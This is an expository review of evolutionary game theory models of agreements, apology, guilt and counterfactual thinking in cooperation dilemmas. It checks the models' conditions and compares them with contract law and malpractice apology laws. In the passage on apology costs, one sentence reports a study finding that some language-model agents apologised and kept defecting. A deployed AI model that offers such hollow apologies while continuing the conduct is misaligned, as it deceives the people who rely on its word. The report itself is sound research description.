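Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues also modelled proposers who must pay before they know whether the other player will accept, as someone who hires a lawyer to draft a contract may have to. A lone proposer among defectors then loses ε in every meeting, while the defectors lose nothing. When the researchers removed free-riders from this version, defectors took over. Free-riders behave just like defectors until somebody proposes, so they can accumulate among defectors at no disadvantage and give the first proposers partners. If proposers pay only after acceptance,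 free-riders don't help in this way and slightly reduce cooperation. In repeated games, where one payment covers many rounds, there was generally more cooperation without free-riders.

A proposer who could tell in advance who will cooperate would not need an agreement. *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas* (Han, Santos and colleagues, 2015) treats intention recognition as a way to avoid the cost of commitments. According to Han and Pereira, agents do best to rely on recognition alone when it is accurate and they can be confident in it, and to make agreements when it is not.

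### Agreements in groups

Han and Pereira describe a public goods game in which proposers ask all the other group members to commit to contributing, and anyone who commits but does not contribute must compensate the proposers. If even one member refuses to commit, proposers can cancel the project, a strategy called AVOID. Everyone then gets nothing, including those who were willing to contribute. Under the alternative, RESTRICT, proposers go ahead and give up some of their own payoff to limit what non-committers gain from the project.

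Both strategies promoted cooperation when the agreement took few enough resources relative to the benefit. RESTRICT led to more contributions, especially in large groups and for very productive projects, even when restricting took considerable resources. Group size may matter because unanimous consent is harder to get in larger groups. If each other member independently accepts with probability 0.9, a proposer gets everyone's consent 73% of the time in a group of four but only 39% of the time in a group of ten.

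Restricting access is not always possible, since nobody can keep clean air from those who did not pay for it. In another model, proposers go ahead if a minimum number of members commit, as many treaties do. In the group of ten, tolerating two refusals raises the chance of going ahead from 39% to 95%. But the minimum must not be too low, because contributors gain only if their number exceeds the group size divided by the multiplication factor F. A group of ten needs four contributors if F = 3 but nine if F = 1.2. Consistent with this, Han and Pereira report that the best minimum rises as the dilemma becomes harsher and the agreement costlier to arrange. They add that agreements lasting for several encounters require stricter treatment of fakers.

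The members can also leave the arranging and monitoring to an institution, which may charge a fee to everyone who commits. In the group's model, this worked better than leaving the initiative to individuals, provided that the institution set the right minimum, which had to be stricter than before. The advantage follows largely from the model's set-up, because free-riders profit by letting others pay for the agreement, and they cannot do this when no member has to volunteer. Han and Pereira have in mind an institution that costs nothing to run or that itself gains from cooperation, such as a government arranging public transport, so their result gives no reason to expect the same from a corrupt or expensive one.

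### Agreements and punishment

Much earlier work explained cooperation by costly punishment. A punisher cooperates and, if the other player defects, pays ε to take δ away from it. The pairwise test against defectors then reads

(b − c) + (−c − ε) > (b − δ) + 0

or δ > 2c + ε. With c = 1 and ε = 0.05, punishers need δ above 2.05, while proposers need only 1.04 against fakers. The difference in the simulations was larger. At that cost, as Han and colleagues found, punishers had to take about 14 from each defector to produce as much cooperation as agreements did. A punisher has already lost c to the defector and pays again to retaliate. A proposer either stays out of the game or receives compensation.

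Punishment sustains cooperation better than prior agreements when agreements are costly to arrange. Free-riders can then spread among proposers without breaking an agreement, but punishers can still penalise them for defecting. Since the two methods deal with different offenders, in 2016 Han and Lenaerts combined them in a strategy that uses each with some probability. Han and Pereira report that this strategy produced more cooperation than either method alone. The gain was greatest when punishing was costly and its impact on the offender reached a certain threshold.

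Defectors can use punishment too. If they punish cooperators, which researchers call antisocial punishment, cooperation may fail to spread. Agreements avoid this problem because they penalise only those who accept and then break them. In another model from 2016, Han put proposers of agreements in the same population as antisocial punishers and punishers of defectors. The proposers held the antisocial punishers in check, which let the punishers of defectors establish themselves, as they could not have done alone. These punishers then replaced the proposers, since they kept up cooperation among themselves without giving up payoff to arrange agreements. Cooperation was significantly higher than when either agreements or punishment was missing.

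### Contract penalties

Han and Pereira conclude from the levelling-off that contract law need not set extreme penalties for small matters. They add that such penalties might discourage people from committing, and Pereira and colleagues speak of a "sweet spot". The simulations support only the claim that higher penalties bring little further benefit. In the table above, proposers become slightly more common all the way up to δ = 8, so no intermediate penalty is best. A high penalty also could not deter honest players in this model, because they never have to pay it.

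The sweet spot is therefore the authors' own inference, though a reasonable one, since honest people sometimes break agreements by accident. With b = 2 and c = 1, someone who accidentally breaks one agreement in twenty would gain nothing by accepting an agreement once δ reached 21.

The group's publications also differ on how much compensation is enough. The 2013 article puts the sufficient level at roughly the cost of arranging the agreement plus the cost of cooperating, while the two later surveys say that improvement ends at roughly the arranging cost plus the benefit of cooperation. In the worked example, these levels are 1.25, just above the minimum at which proposers beat fakers, and 2.25, close to where the gains flatten out.

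Courts also limit contractual penalties. Since the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi*, English courts refuse to enforce a sum due on breach if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in performance. French and Portuguese judges may reduce a penalty that is manifestly excessive. If a contract names no sum, ordinary damages are usually meant to put the innocent party in the position they would have been in had the contract been performed. Han and Pereira do not compare their threshold with these rules, but the comparison can be made within their model. A proposer whose partner defects misses out on b, so ordinary damages correspond to δ = b.

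That is always enough to beat fakers if the agreement was worth arranging. When ε is below 2(b − c)/3, the required compensation, c + 3ε/4, is less than halfway from c to b. In the example, the population consists entirely of proposers 64% of the time with ordinary damages of 2, and doubling the damages raises this only to 68%. This result is consistent with the courts' reluctance to enforce penalties far above the loss.

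The agreement holds only if victims can expect to collect damages. In the example, damages of 2 no longer satisfy the condition if the chance of recovering them falls below 59%, and lawsuits are often too slow or expensive to be worth bringing. A higher agreed sum would make up for the lower chance of recovery, but a strict limit on penalties could prohibit it.

Contract law also considers what an agreement is for, and courts refuse to enforce a price-fixing agreement even if all its members have kept to it. The model has no customers or other outsiders whom an agreement could harm. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* argues that commitment can evolve even where it hurts the common good. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. A player committed to refusing low offers can win a larger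 share without increasing the sum.

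## When do apology, forgiveness and guilt help a population cooperate?

When one person breaks an agreement by accident, the two parties may still have to deal with each other. Retaliating can end a relationship that benefits both, but letting the breach pass allows cheats to defect on purpose and claim they made a mistake. Pereira, Han and their colleagues model how apology, forgiveness and guilt can help with this problem. In their models, remorse helps mainly when it lowers the wrongdoer's payoff enough, and the results depend heavily on whether anyone can fake it.

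### How one mistake starts a run of retaliation

The models use a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each round is a donation game with benefit b and cost c. After each round, the same two players meet again with probability ω, so a game lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or ten when ω = 0.9. With probability α, a player makes the opposite of its intended move.

Suppose that Ann and Ben both play tit-for-tat and that Ann defects by mistake in the second round:

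| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | cooperates | defects by mistake | cooperates | defects | cooperates |
| Ben | cooperates | cooperates | defects | cooperates | defects |

Ann and Ben each copy the other's last move, so after one mistake they take turns defecting until another occurs. With b = 2 and c = 1, each averages 0.5 a round instead of the 1 they would get if both cooperated. If Ann then cooperates by mistake in round 4, both cooperate from then on, but if Ben defects by mistake in that round, both defect from then on.

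Generous tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, can end such a run. But unconditional cooperators can spread by chance among generous players, and defectors then exploit them. Neither strategy lets Ann tell Ben that she made a mistake, or make up for it, before the next round.

### Apology as a payment

In 2013, Han, Pereira and colleagues, in *Why Is It So Hard to Say Sorry?*, added an explicit apology. A player who has defected can pay the other an amount γ before the next round, and the apology consists entirely of this payment. With b = 2 and c = 1, a round in which one player defects and then apologises ends as follows:

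| Apology γ | Defector ends with | Victim ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |

Cooperating earns 1 a round. If an apology costs less than 1, a player does better by defecting and apologising in every round than by cooperating. An apology of 2 leaves the victim as well off as mutual cooperation would have, like ordinary damages for breach of contract. If the apology is more than 2, the victim profits from the other player's mistake.

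Han and colleagues combine the apology with a prior agreement. A proposer pays ε to arrange the agreement before the first round, cooperates, and pays γ whenever it defects by mistake. If its partner defects without apologising, the partner owes compensation δ and the two stop playing. Proposers compete with unconditional cooperators, who accept agreements and apologise for their mistakes, and with three kinds of defector:

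- A pure defector refuses every agreement.
- A fake apologiser accepts the agreement, then defects and does not apologise, though it accepts apologies from others.
- A fake committer accepts the agreement, defects in every round and apologises each time to keep the relationship going.

The size of the apology matters most against fake committers. Proposers are risk-dominant over them if

γ > c + 3ε(1 − ω) / (4(1 − 2α))

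The last term is small because the proposer incurs ε only once for a game of many rounds. With c = 1, ω = 0.9, ε = 1 and a 5% error rate, the apology must exceed 1.08. Repetition also makes agreements with a high ε worthwhile. With b = 2, proposers are risk-dominant over pure defectors if ε is below 18, compared with a limit of 2 in a single game without mistakes. Against fake apologisers, who never incur γ, proposers rely on the compensation δ.

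Han and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 with γ = 2, δ = 2.5 and β = 0.1. For comparison, they ran a version without agreements, which sets ε and δ to zero and adds a strategy that cooperates but never apologises for its mistakes. The population spent these shares of its time in each uniform state:

| Everyone in the population is | With agreements | Without agreements |
|---|---|---|
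| An honest apologiser | 75% | 23% |
| A fake apologiser | 6% | 48% |
| A pure defector | 10% | 18% |
| A fake committer | 5% | 8% |
| An unconditional cooperator | 4% | 0% |
| A cooperator who never apologises | not included | 2% |

At error rates up to 20%, proposers also did best when the researchers added tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay-lose-shift. Without the proposers, defectors took over that mixture.

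Apologies that cost too little failed with or without an agreement. Without an agreement, raising the cost helped up to a point and then hurt. With one, the best apology cost much more, and that cost rose with the benefit-to-cost ratio. Han and colleagues conclude that commitments make apologies more sincere, where "sincere" means costly.

### How much does the agreement add?

The contrast between 75% and 23% is less secure than it looks, because it depends on how the model treats a fake apologiser who loses its partner. In the version without agreements, the payoff table gives a fake apologiser 1.05 a round against an honest one, slightly more than the 0.95 that two honest apologisers each earn. But the fake apologiser collects the benefit only about once before its partner stops playing. Averaged over the ten rounds the game would have lasted, it earns about 0.2 a round. If payoffs were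 averaged this way, honest apologisers would beat fake ones without any agreement, because they stop playing with them.

Han and colleagues report that their results still hold if the players go on defecting against each other instead of stopping. This barely changes the fake apologiser's total payoff, because mutual defection gives both players zero except when one occasionally makes a mistake. Its main loss is the benefit of having a cooperative partner.

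They state that, without an agreement, honest apologisers beat fake ones only if the benefit is more than six times the cost. But recalculating from their payoff table gives about 3.4 times for the example above, which is still well over the ratio of 2 in the simulation.

The lower limit on the cost of an apology holds despite these doubts. An agent that can regain favour with an apology that costs less than cooperating has no reason to cooperate, however one counts the rounds. It remains open whether apologies need a formal agreement behind them or just a partner who can leave. Where leaving may not be possible, as between neighbours or divorced parents, an agreement with a penalty could make apologies effective.

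### Revenge

An agreement that ends at the first defection does not last long when players often make mistakes. If two honest players each err 1% of the time in a game averaging ten rounds, the agreement covers about 8.5 rounds, including the one in which it breaks. If they each err 10% of the time, it covers about 3.7. At that higher rate, most of the game takes place without an agreement, so how the players behave after the break matters more than how they behave before it.

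*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) examines this period. Each of the model's 20 strategies specifies whether to propose, accept or refuse agreements and whether to cooperate under one. It also specifies how to play without an agreement: always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or do the reverse of tit-for-tat. The researchers also varied whether agents keep playing after an agreement is refused or broken.

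With b/c = 2, ε = 0.25, δ = 4 and ω = 0.9, the most successful agents proposed agreements, cooperated under them, and defected for the rest of the game once an agreement broke, a strategy Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues call revenge. Agents who stopped playing after a break remained competitive only at error rates below 10%. When agents always kept playing, about 60% of behaviour was cooperative, more than without agreements.

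The agents give up nothing to hurt the offender, although the word "revenge" suggests they do. Mutual defection gives a payoff of zero, the same as not playing, and defecting against someone who still cooperates gives b. Apart from the effect of mistakes, defecting after the other player breaks an agreement is therefore never worse than leaving. The finding shows that agents gain by withdrawing cooperation from those who break agreements, but it does not explain why anyone would accept a loss to take revenge.

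Without agreements and with few mistakes, tit-for-tat was the most important strategy in the same game. Once agents could make agreements, those that did better than tit-for-tat cooperated unconditionally while the agreement lasted and defected afterwards. They based their decision to cooperate on whether the agreement still held, rather than on the other player's last move.

### The price of forgiveness

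Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let agents apologise within an agreement by paying γ, and assumed that partners forgive if and only if they receive an apology, so an honest mistake no longer had to end the relationship. At a 10% error rate, cooperation was much higher than with revenge alone, provided that γ exceeded c. Honest apologisers were most common when γ was between c and δ (1 and 4 in the example).

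When an apology cost less than c, forgiveness led to worse outcomes than revenge. Agents who proposed or accepted agreements, defected in every round and apologised each time took over the population. If apologies cost nothing, which is equivalent to forgiving without an apology, forgivers do better only when the benefit of cooperation is much larger than its cost.

γ also has an upper limit, which is higher than δ. At a 10% error rate and δ = 4, honest apologisers prevailed until γ reached about 7, after which agents who refused to apologise and took revenge did better. The limit is probably higher than δ because an apology keeps the partner, whereas a player who breaks off loses both δ and the partner. A player with many rounds ahead can therefore benefit from giving up somewhat more than δ to stay in the relationship.

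In the last version of the model, each agent's strategy sets both the apology γ it offers and a threshold τ, the smallest apology it will accept. Strategies that demanded more than they offered always did badly, because a strategy meets more copies of itself as it spreads, and two agents who each offer 2 and demand 3 will never forgive each other. Selection favoured offers in the same range as before and thresholds no higher than the offers. Agents settled more firmly on particular values when mistakes were common. Apologies mattered less in very severe dilemmas, where cooperation brings little benefit.

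An honest apologiser in these models may earn no more than its partner on any particular occasion. It does well because it rarely makes mistakes, while an agent that defects on purpose has to apologise in every round. Requiring the same payment for every apology therefore separates the two. This would fail if the payment were a much smaller burden for some people than for others, which the models exclude by giving every agent the same payoffs. It would also fail if apologies were only words, as they mostly are when language-model agents make them. *From Apology to Action* (2026) found that some of these agents apologised and went on defecting.

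### Guilt as a counter with a cost

The honest apologisers above never mean to defect, but in 2017 Pereira, Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and Han studied agents who defect on purpose and then feel guilty. Each agent has a counter, g, which starts at zero and rises by one whenever the agent does something it considers wrong. When g reaches the agent's threshold, G, the agent can give up γ of its payoff to lower g by one, and it may also change its behaviour. An agent never feels guilty if G is infinite, and feels guilty after a single offence if G is zero.

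Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023), in *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, built on this model. They consider only these two extreme thresholds and assume that guilty agents punish themselves by losing γ, which does not go to the victim. All guilt-prone agents in their model defect in the first round. Some then reform and cooperate, while others keep defecting and lose γ every time. The model has no accidental moves.

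The model also distinguishes two kinds of guilt. An agent with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever it defects, regardless of what its partner does. An agent with social guilt feels no guilt towards a partner who defects without remorse, and it must observe its partner, at a cost γₛ, to find out whether this is the case. The description of social guilt suggests that the partner must also feel guilty, but the published conditions imply that these agents also feel guilty towards unconditional cooperators, who never defect and so have nothing to feel guilty about.

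Over ten rounds with b = 2, c = 1, γ = 1 and no cost of observing others, the player who chooses the row earns:

| | Social guilt | Non-social guilt | Defector | Cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social guilt, reforms | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Non-social guilt, reforms | 8 | 8 | −10 | 10 |
| Unemotional defector | 0 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Unemotional cooperator | 8 | 8 | −10 | 10 |

Two guilty agents earn nothing in the first round. Each then pays 1 for its guilt and cooperates for the next nine rounds, ending with 8. Against a defector, an agent with non-social guilt pays 1, starts cooperating, and is exploited for nine rounds, which earns the defector 18. An agent with social guilt keeps defecting because it sees no remorse in its partner, so the defector earns nothing.

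Cimpeanu and colleagues give the conditions under which socially guilty agents who reform are risk-dominant. For games of ten rounds, they must satisfy

γ + 11γₛ < 9(b − c)

to beat unemotional defectors, and

γ > c + γₛ/9

to beat agents who feel guilty without reforming. The 11 in the first condition arises because a socially guilty agent pays to observe an unrepentant defector in all ten rounds, and pays once more when it meets another agent of its own kind. With b = 2 and c = 1, both conditions can hold only if observing others costs less than about 0.72 a round. If it costs nothing, γ has to lie between 1 and 9.

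γ has a lower limit for the same reason that the cost of an apology does. A socially guilty agent keeps cooperating with a partner who shows remorse but continues to defect. Only the cost of that remorse stops the partner from gaining by defecting, and a cost below c is too low to do this.

In a well-mixed population of 100, social guilt and cooperation were both most common when γ was near c and observing others reduced payoffs only slightly. Non-social guilt did not evolve. Raising γ further led to more defectors, although socially guilty agents still beat them in a direct contest. This happened because unconditional cooperators, who cooperate from the first round and lose no payoff to guilt, replace guilty agents once γ is large enough. Defectors then replace the cooperators, much as they do when unconditional cooperators spread among people who propose agreements.

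### Guilt on networks

Agents with non-social guilt save γₛ because they do not observe others, but this advantage does not show in a well-mixed population. Cimpeanu and colleagues therefore put all six strategies on two kinds of network, where agents play with and imitate only their neighbours. One was a square grid of 900 agents with four neighbours each. The other was a scale-free network of 1,000 agents with an average of four connections each, in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few.

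On the grid, with b = 2 and little or no cost of observing others, social guilt dominated for values of γ from about 1 to 8, instead of only near c. With b = 4, unconditional cooperators prevailed over much of the range, and social guilt prevailed when γ was high. Non-social guilt also survived at some intermediate values of γ. In the scale-free network with b = 4, non-social guilt was common almost everywhere, and cooperation was higher than on the grid. With b = 2, the two networks gave similar results.

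Clustering explains the difference. An agent that feels guilt loses badly among defectors, but in a cluster of cooperators and other guilt-prone agents it rarely meets anyone who exploits it. It then doesn't have to give up payoff to check whether its neighbours feel remorse.

Networks also help cooperators who feel no guilt, so guilt does not explain all the cooperation that appears on them. On the grid at b = 4, for example, unconditional cooperators dominate. Guilt seems to add most to cooperation where the benefit is low and the cost of observing others is small. Guilt would also be most useful under those conditions to a designer who followed Han's suggestion of building it into artificial agents to keep their behaviour in line with what people expect.

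### Guilt that makes an apology credible

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad* (2018), Sarita Rosenstock and Cailin O'Connor connect guilt to apology instead of self-punishment. They describe partners who regularly share meat after a hunt. One fails to share because he is especially hungry, the other refuses to share next time, and the retaliation continues. Someone who apologises and accepts apologies can stop the retaliation. But the apology has to lower the apologiser's payoff, be hard to fake, or both, and guilt can give it either property.

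Rosenstock and O'Connor model agents who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and sometimes make mistakes. A guilt-prone agent apologises for its mistakes and accepts others' apologies, but stops cooperating with a partner who defects without offering a credible apology. It competes with cooperators, defectors, agents who never cooperate again after a single defection, and fakers who apologise but keep defecting. Guilt was more likely to evolve when interactions were long, apologising reduced an agent's payoff only slightly or moderately, and guilt was hard to fake.

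A small calculation shows how cost and credibility can replace each other. Suppose that a faker defects in every round and pays γ for an apology, which its partner believes with probability p. Once the partner disbelieves an apology, it never cooperates again. Leaving honest mistakes aside, honesty pays better than faking if

(b − γ)/(1 − pω) < (b − c)/(1 − ω)

If fakers are never found out, p = 1 and the condition reduces to γ > c, the limit that recurs in the group's models. With b = 2, c = 1 and ω = 0.9, even an apology that costs nothing meets the condition if partners disbelieve a faker more than 11% of the time. If the apology costs 0.5, a detection rate of just under 6% is enough. These rates can be low because a long relationship gives partners many chances to catch a faker.

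The model of social guilt omits fake guilt, since none of the six strategies can look guilty without losing payoff. An agent that could do so would earn 18 over ten rounds against a socially guilty partner, who would reform and keep cooperating, whereas two honest guilty agents earn 8 each. The model by Cimpeanu and colleagues deducts payoff from agents for observing guilt but assumes that they always observe it correctly. Its result therefore holds for guilt that nobody can fake, which Rosenstock and O'Connor identify as a condition for guilt to evolve rather than something to take for granted.

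### Is a self-imposed cost guilt?

An obvious objection is that a counter and a penalty leave out everything people mean by guilt. Cimpeanu and colleagues' own description of guilt is much richer than their model. Following the psychologist Michael Tomasello, they describe a guilty person as someone who judged an act to be right and now thinks that judgement was wrong. They also distinguish guilt from shame, which concerns the sort of person one is and makes people hide. Their agents make no such distinctions, and much the same description would fit a smoker who puts a coin in a jar after every cigarette.

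Han and Pereira reply with functionalism, which allows a program to have guilt without a human body. This answers the objection that only living things can feel guilty, but it does not show that this program feels guilt. Functionalists define a mental state partly by what causes it and how it affects other mental states. Guilt normally follows from a belief that one has done wrong, but the agents have no beliefs about right and wrong, and the counter rises when they defect because the programmer chose that rule.

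The objection matters little to the question of what spreads in a population, since only behaviour affects payoffs. But fear of divine punishment or a habit of doing penance could also make people accept a penalty for an offence and then reform, so the result cannot show that a society should encourage guilt in particular. O'Connor reports that guilt has a biological component, since sociopaths seem to lack the normal capacity for it, but that culture and moral education affect how often and how strongly people feel it.

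Han and Pereira have proposed a model closer to ordinary guilt. A guilty agent would be more likely to apologise and would offer more than the standard apology, and its partner would forgive more readily. They predict that this would make cooperation spread faster. The prediction is plausible where the standard apology falls just short of what the partner demands. If the standard apology is already large enough, then judging by the models of apology, offering more could make guilty agents less successful.

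### Apology laws and medical malpractice

Several of the group's papers mention doctors who apologise for errors. Han and colleagues state that these apologies lead to fewer lawsuits and lower settlements, and Pereira and colleagues list malpractice among the situations where apologies restore goodwill. Neither paper tests these claims, but American law provides something close to an experiment.

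A doctor's apology to a patient can be used in court as evidence of fault. Most American states have passed apology laws, which make such apologies inadmissible. Many protect only expressions of sympathy, while some also protect admissions of fault. Legislators hoped that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less.

In the models, such a law lowers γ. If a doctor loses almost nothing by apologising without legal risk, patients should learn that careless doctors apologise as readily as careful ones, and apologies should lose their effect. But γ can also be too high in the models. If an apology could previously make a doctor lose a lawsuit, γ may have been so high that hardly anyone apologised, and lowering it could bring it into the useful range. The prediction therefore depends on how high γ was before the law and how far the law reduced it.

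Two research teams compared states before and after they passed these laws, using states without them as a control, and reached different conclusions. In *Does Sorry Work?* (2011), Benjamin Ho and Elaine Liu found that the laws sped up settlements, and that payments and settlement times fell most in cases with severe injuries. In a companion article, they estimated that an apology reduced the average payment by $32,000.

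Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi found no such benefit in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019). They studied eight years of claims from a national insurer that covered 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. Apology laws raised both the probability of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect on either for surgeons.

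Differences in the data may explain part of the disagreement. Ho and Liu used a federal register of malpractice payments, which leaves out claims that ended without a payment. McMichael and colleagues had data on all claims against the doctors in their sample, including unsuccessful ones, but only for a single specialty. Their data are better suited to testing whether patients sue less. However, both studies measure the effect of the laws rather than of apologies themselves, and a law can fail because doctors do not apologise more often.

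Neither result clearly supports the models, because they can accommodate both. Faster and cheaper settlements would fit a fall in γ from too high a level, while no effect on surgeons would fit a fall to a level too low for an apology to mean anything. Either result could count in the models' favour only with an independent measure of γ, which nobody has provided.

The increase in lawsuits against non-surgeons is harder to explain with the group's models. McMichael and colleagues suggest that an apology may tell patients about an error they would not otherwise have discovered. Patients usually know when an operation has gone wrong, but may not know that a doctor overlooked something in a test result. In the models, both players see every defection as soon as it happens, so an apology can never reveal one. The models also assume that the two players will meet again, which gives the victim a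 reason to forgive. A patient who can choose another doctor may not have that reason.

In the models, payment makes an apology effective. An apology that comes with compensation is closer to this than the apology laws are, since those laws protect a doctor's words but give the patient nothing. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to admit errors to patients and to offer them money when it found itself at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that the rate of new lawsuits had fallen by about two thirds. The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may not explain the whole fall.

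## What changes when some agents ask what would have happened had they acted otherwise?

So far, agents have changed their strategy by imitating someone who earns more. An agent capable of counterfactual thinking instead asks what it would have earned had it acted otherwise, and tends to switch if it would have earned more. Pereira and Santos found that this ability makes little difference in a prisoner's dilemma, but can lead a whole population to cooperate when a benefit requires a minimum number of contributors. They also suggest that a few artificial agents that reason this way could steer a society of people, but their model supports this much less well than it supports the finding about minimum numbers.

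### The two ways of revising a strategy

Under social learning, an agent compares its payoff with a role model's and copies the role model with the probability given by the Fermi rule. A counterfactual thinker uses the same formula with a different comparison:

probability of switching = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(payoff from the other action − own payoff)))

Pereira and Santos introduce the comparison as a question about the game just played, assuming that the other players would have acted as they did, but their equations use average payoffs over all the groups an agent might join. If k agents in the population contribute, an agent that does not contribute compares its average payoff with what a contributor would earn on average if k + 1 agents contributed. A contributor compares its average payoff with what a non-contributor would earn on average if k − 1 agents contributed. The agent therefore evaluates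 a general policy of contributing, whereas a court that asks whether an act caused a harm considers a single occasion.

Unlike imitation, this comparison keeps everyone else's behaviour the same. In the earlier donation game with 20 agents, an imitator would compare payoffs that differ by 1.1, while a counterfactual thinker would find a difference of exactly 1, the cost of cooperating.

Unlike an imitator, a counterfactual thinker can also adopt an action that nobody else uses, without a mutation. As an approximate rule, the number of contributors in a population of counterfactual thinkers therefore tends to rise whenever the probability that one of them would choose to contribute is higher than the share who already do.

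Pereira and Santos acknowledge the strong assumption that agents know what payoff the other action would have given them. They use β to represent the errors agents make in guessing this payoff.

### A stag hunt for six players

Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, introduced the public goods game with a threshold that Pereira and Santos use. In the main example, groups have six members, a contribution costs 1, the multiplication factor F is 5.5 and the threshold is three contributors. Above the threshold, each contribution returns 5.5/6, or about 0.92, to every member, including the contributor. A member therefore earns:

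| Others who contribute | Contribute | Withhold | Gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 2.67 | 2.75 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 3.58 | 3.67 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 4.50 | 4.58 | −0.08 |

Contributing pays only for a member whose contribution completes the required three. How often that happens depends on how many people in the population contribute. In a very large population with randomly formed groups, the chances are as follows:

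| Share of population contributing | Fewer than two others contribute | Exactly two | Three or more | Average gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 7% | 1% | −0.79 |
| 30% | 53% | 31% | 16% | 0.00 |
| 50% | 19% | 31% | 50% | 0.32 |
| 80% | 1% | 5% | 94% | 0.00 |
| 90% | 0% | 1% | 99% | −0.07 |

When fewer than 30% contribute, most contributions are wasted and the share of contributors falls towards zero. Above 30%, a contribution is decisive often enough to be worthwhile, so the share rises. It stops rising at about 80%, because most groups then reach the threshold without any particular member's help and withholding gives a slightly higher payoff. The population has two basins of attraction, which are ranges of starting points that lead to different outcomes. One leads to nobody contributing, and the other leads to a stable mixture of many contributors and a few free-riders.

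### What counterfactual thinking does in a population of 50

With β = 5 and a mutation rate of 1%, a population of 50 imitators had few contributors most of the time, while counterfactual thinkers spent most of their time in the stable mixture.

Recalculating from their formulas shows that the difference arises in how many contributors are needed before the number tends to grow. Imitators need 17 and counterfactual thinkers need only 12, although the mixture contains about 34 or 35 contributors under either rule. With 12 contributors, contributing still loses 0.18 on average, but at β = 5 a counterfactual thinker makes enough errors to contribute anyway with probability 0.29. Because only 24% already contribute, the number tends to rise.

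If agents judged only the game they had just played, as the verbal description suggests they do, about seven contributors would be enough. A member whose group fell one contributor short would see that contributing would have gained them 1.75, and would almost certainly switch. The equations instead average this gain with the results from all the groups in which contributing would not have helped.

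The average payoffs do not by themselves explain why counterfactual thinkers spend so much time cooperating. Without mutation, the stationary distribution under their rule has an exact form:

time with k contributors ∝ (ways of choosing k agents out of 50) × exp(β × G)

Here G is the sum of the average gains to each new contributor as the number of contributors rises from 0 to k. The first 15 contributors lose 8.88 in total and the next 19 gain 4.99, so G is −3.89 for 34 contributors. With β = 5, payoffs alone would make 34 contributors about 275 million times rarer than none. But there are 4.9 trillion ways of choosing 34 agents out of 50 and one way of choosing none, so overall 34 contributors are about 18,000 times as common as none.

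Counterfactual thinkers cooperate largely because they decide independently of one another. If agents tossed coins to decide, then most of the time about half of them would contribute too. Imitators copy each other, and in this game they usually all end up not contributing. The model's counterfactual thinkers both consider alternatives and avoid copying others, so the model cannot separate the benefits of the two.

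### Why the effect is slight in a prisoner's dilemma

With a threshold of one contributor, the game becomes an ordinary public goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for many players. Contributing then lowers an agent's payoff by 0.08 whatever the others do, so an agent that considers the alternative always finds that withholding is better. Counterfactual thinking helps people find the better of two stable outcomes, but this game has only one. Pereira and Santos report that the two rules give equivalent results here, with defection taking over.

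Counterfactual thinkers rarely cooperate when doing so greatly reduces their payoff. In a donation game with a cost of 1 and β = 5, a counterfactual thinker cooperates with a probability of only 0.7%. But if contributing reduces the payoff by only 0.08, with the same β, the published formulas imply that about 40% of counterfactual thinkers would contribute, compared with 2–3% of imitators. These contributions are mistakes by the agents' own standard, since an agent that estimated its payoffs perfectly would always withhold.

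Pereira and Santos add that many known ways of promoting cooperation, such as commitments and reputations, turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem. Counterfactual thinking could then help people reach the cooperative outcome. Pereira and Santos did not simulate counterfactual thinking combined with any of these mechanisms.

### How many counterfactual thinkers are needed?

In a further simulation, agents imitated on some occasions and thought counterfactually on others. Pereira and Santos concluded that a "tiny prevalence" of counterfactual thinking was enough to make a population of social learners highly cooperative. In later work, they gave 10% as an example of such a minority.

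Recalculating the example with a threshold of three gives a less dramatic result. If agents reason counterfactually in 10% of their revisions, the number of contributors needed for their number to grow falls only from 17 to 16, and the population still spends more than 99% of its time with hardly any contributors. At about 30%, it spends half its time in the cooperative mixture, so counterfactual reasoning can have a large effect even when agents use it in a minority of revisions. The necessary share also depends on β, the mutation rate and the population size, so it doesn't show how many people in a real society would have to think this way.

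### Treaties that need a minimum number of ratifications

Pereira and Santos later proposed applying counterfactual thinking to international agreements. In that setting, the example above becomes six countries negotiating a treaty that needs three ratifications. A government that looks at how the others have acted can see that it would gain 1.75 by providing the third ratification, while a government that imitates successful neighbours might copy one that has not ratified. Counterfactual thinking could therefore help a treaty reach its threshold where imitation would fail.

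Russia's ratification in 2004 was decisive in bringing the Kyoto Protocol on climate change into force. The protocol needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States declined to ratify, the protocol could not realistically meet the emissions requirement without Russia. Russia could therefore see that its decision mattered, while most small countries could reasonably conclude that theirs did not. The model leaves out this difference because it treats all players as equally important.

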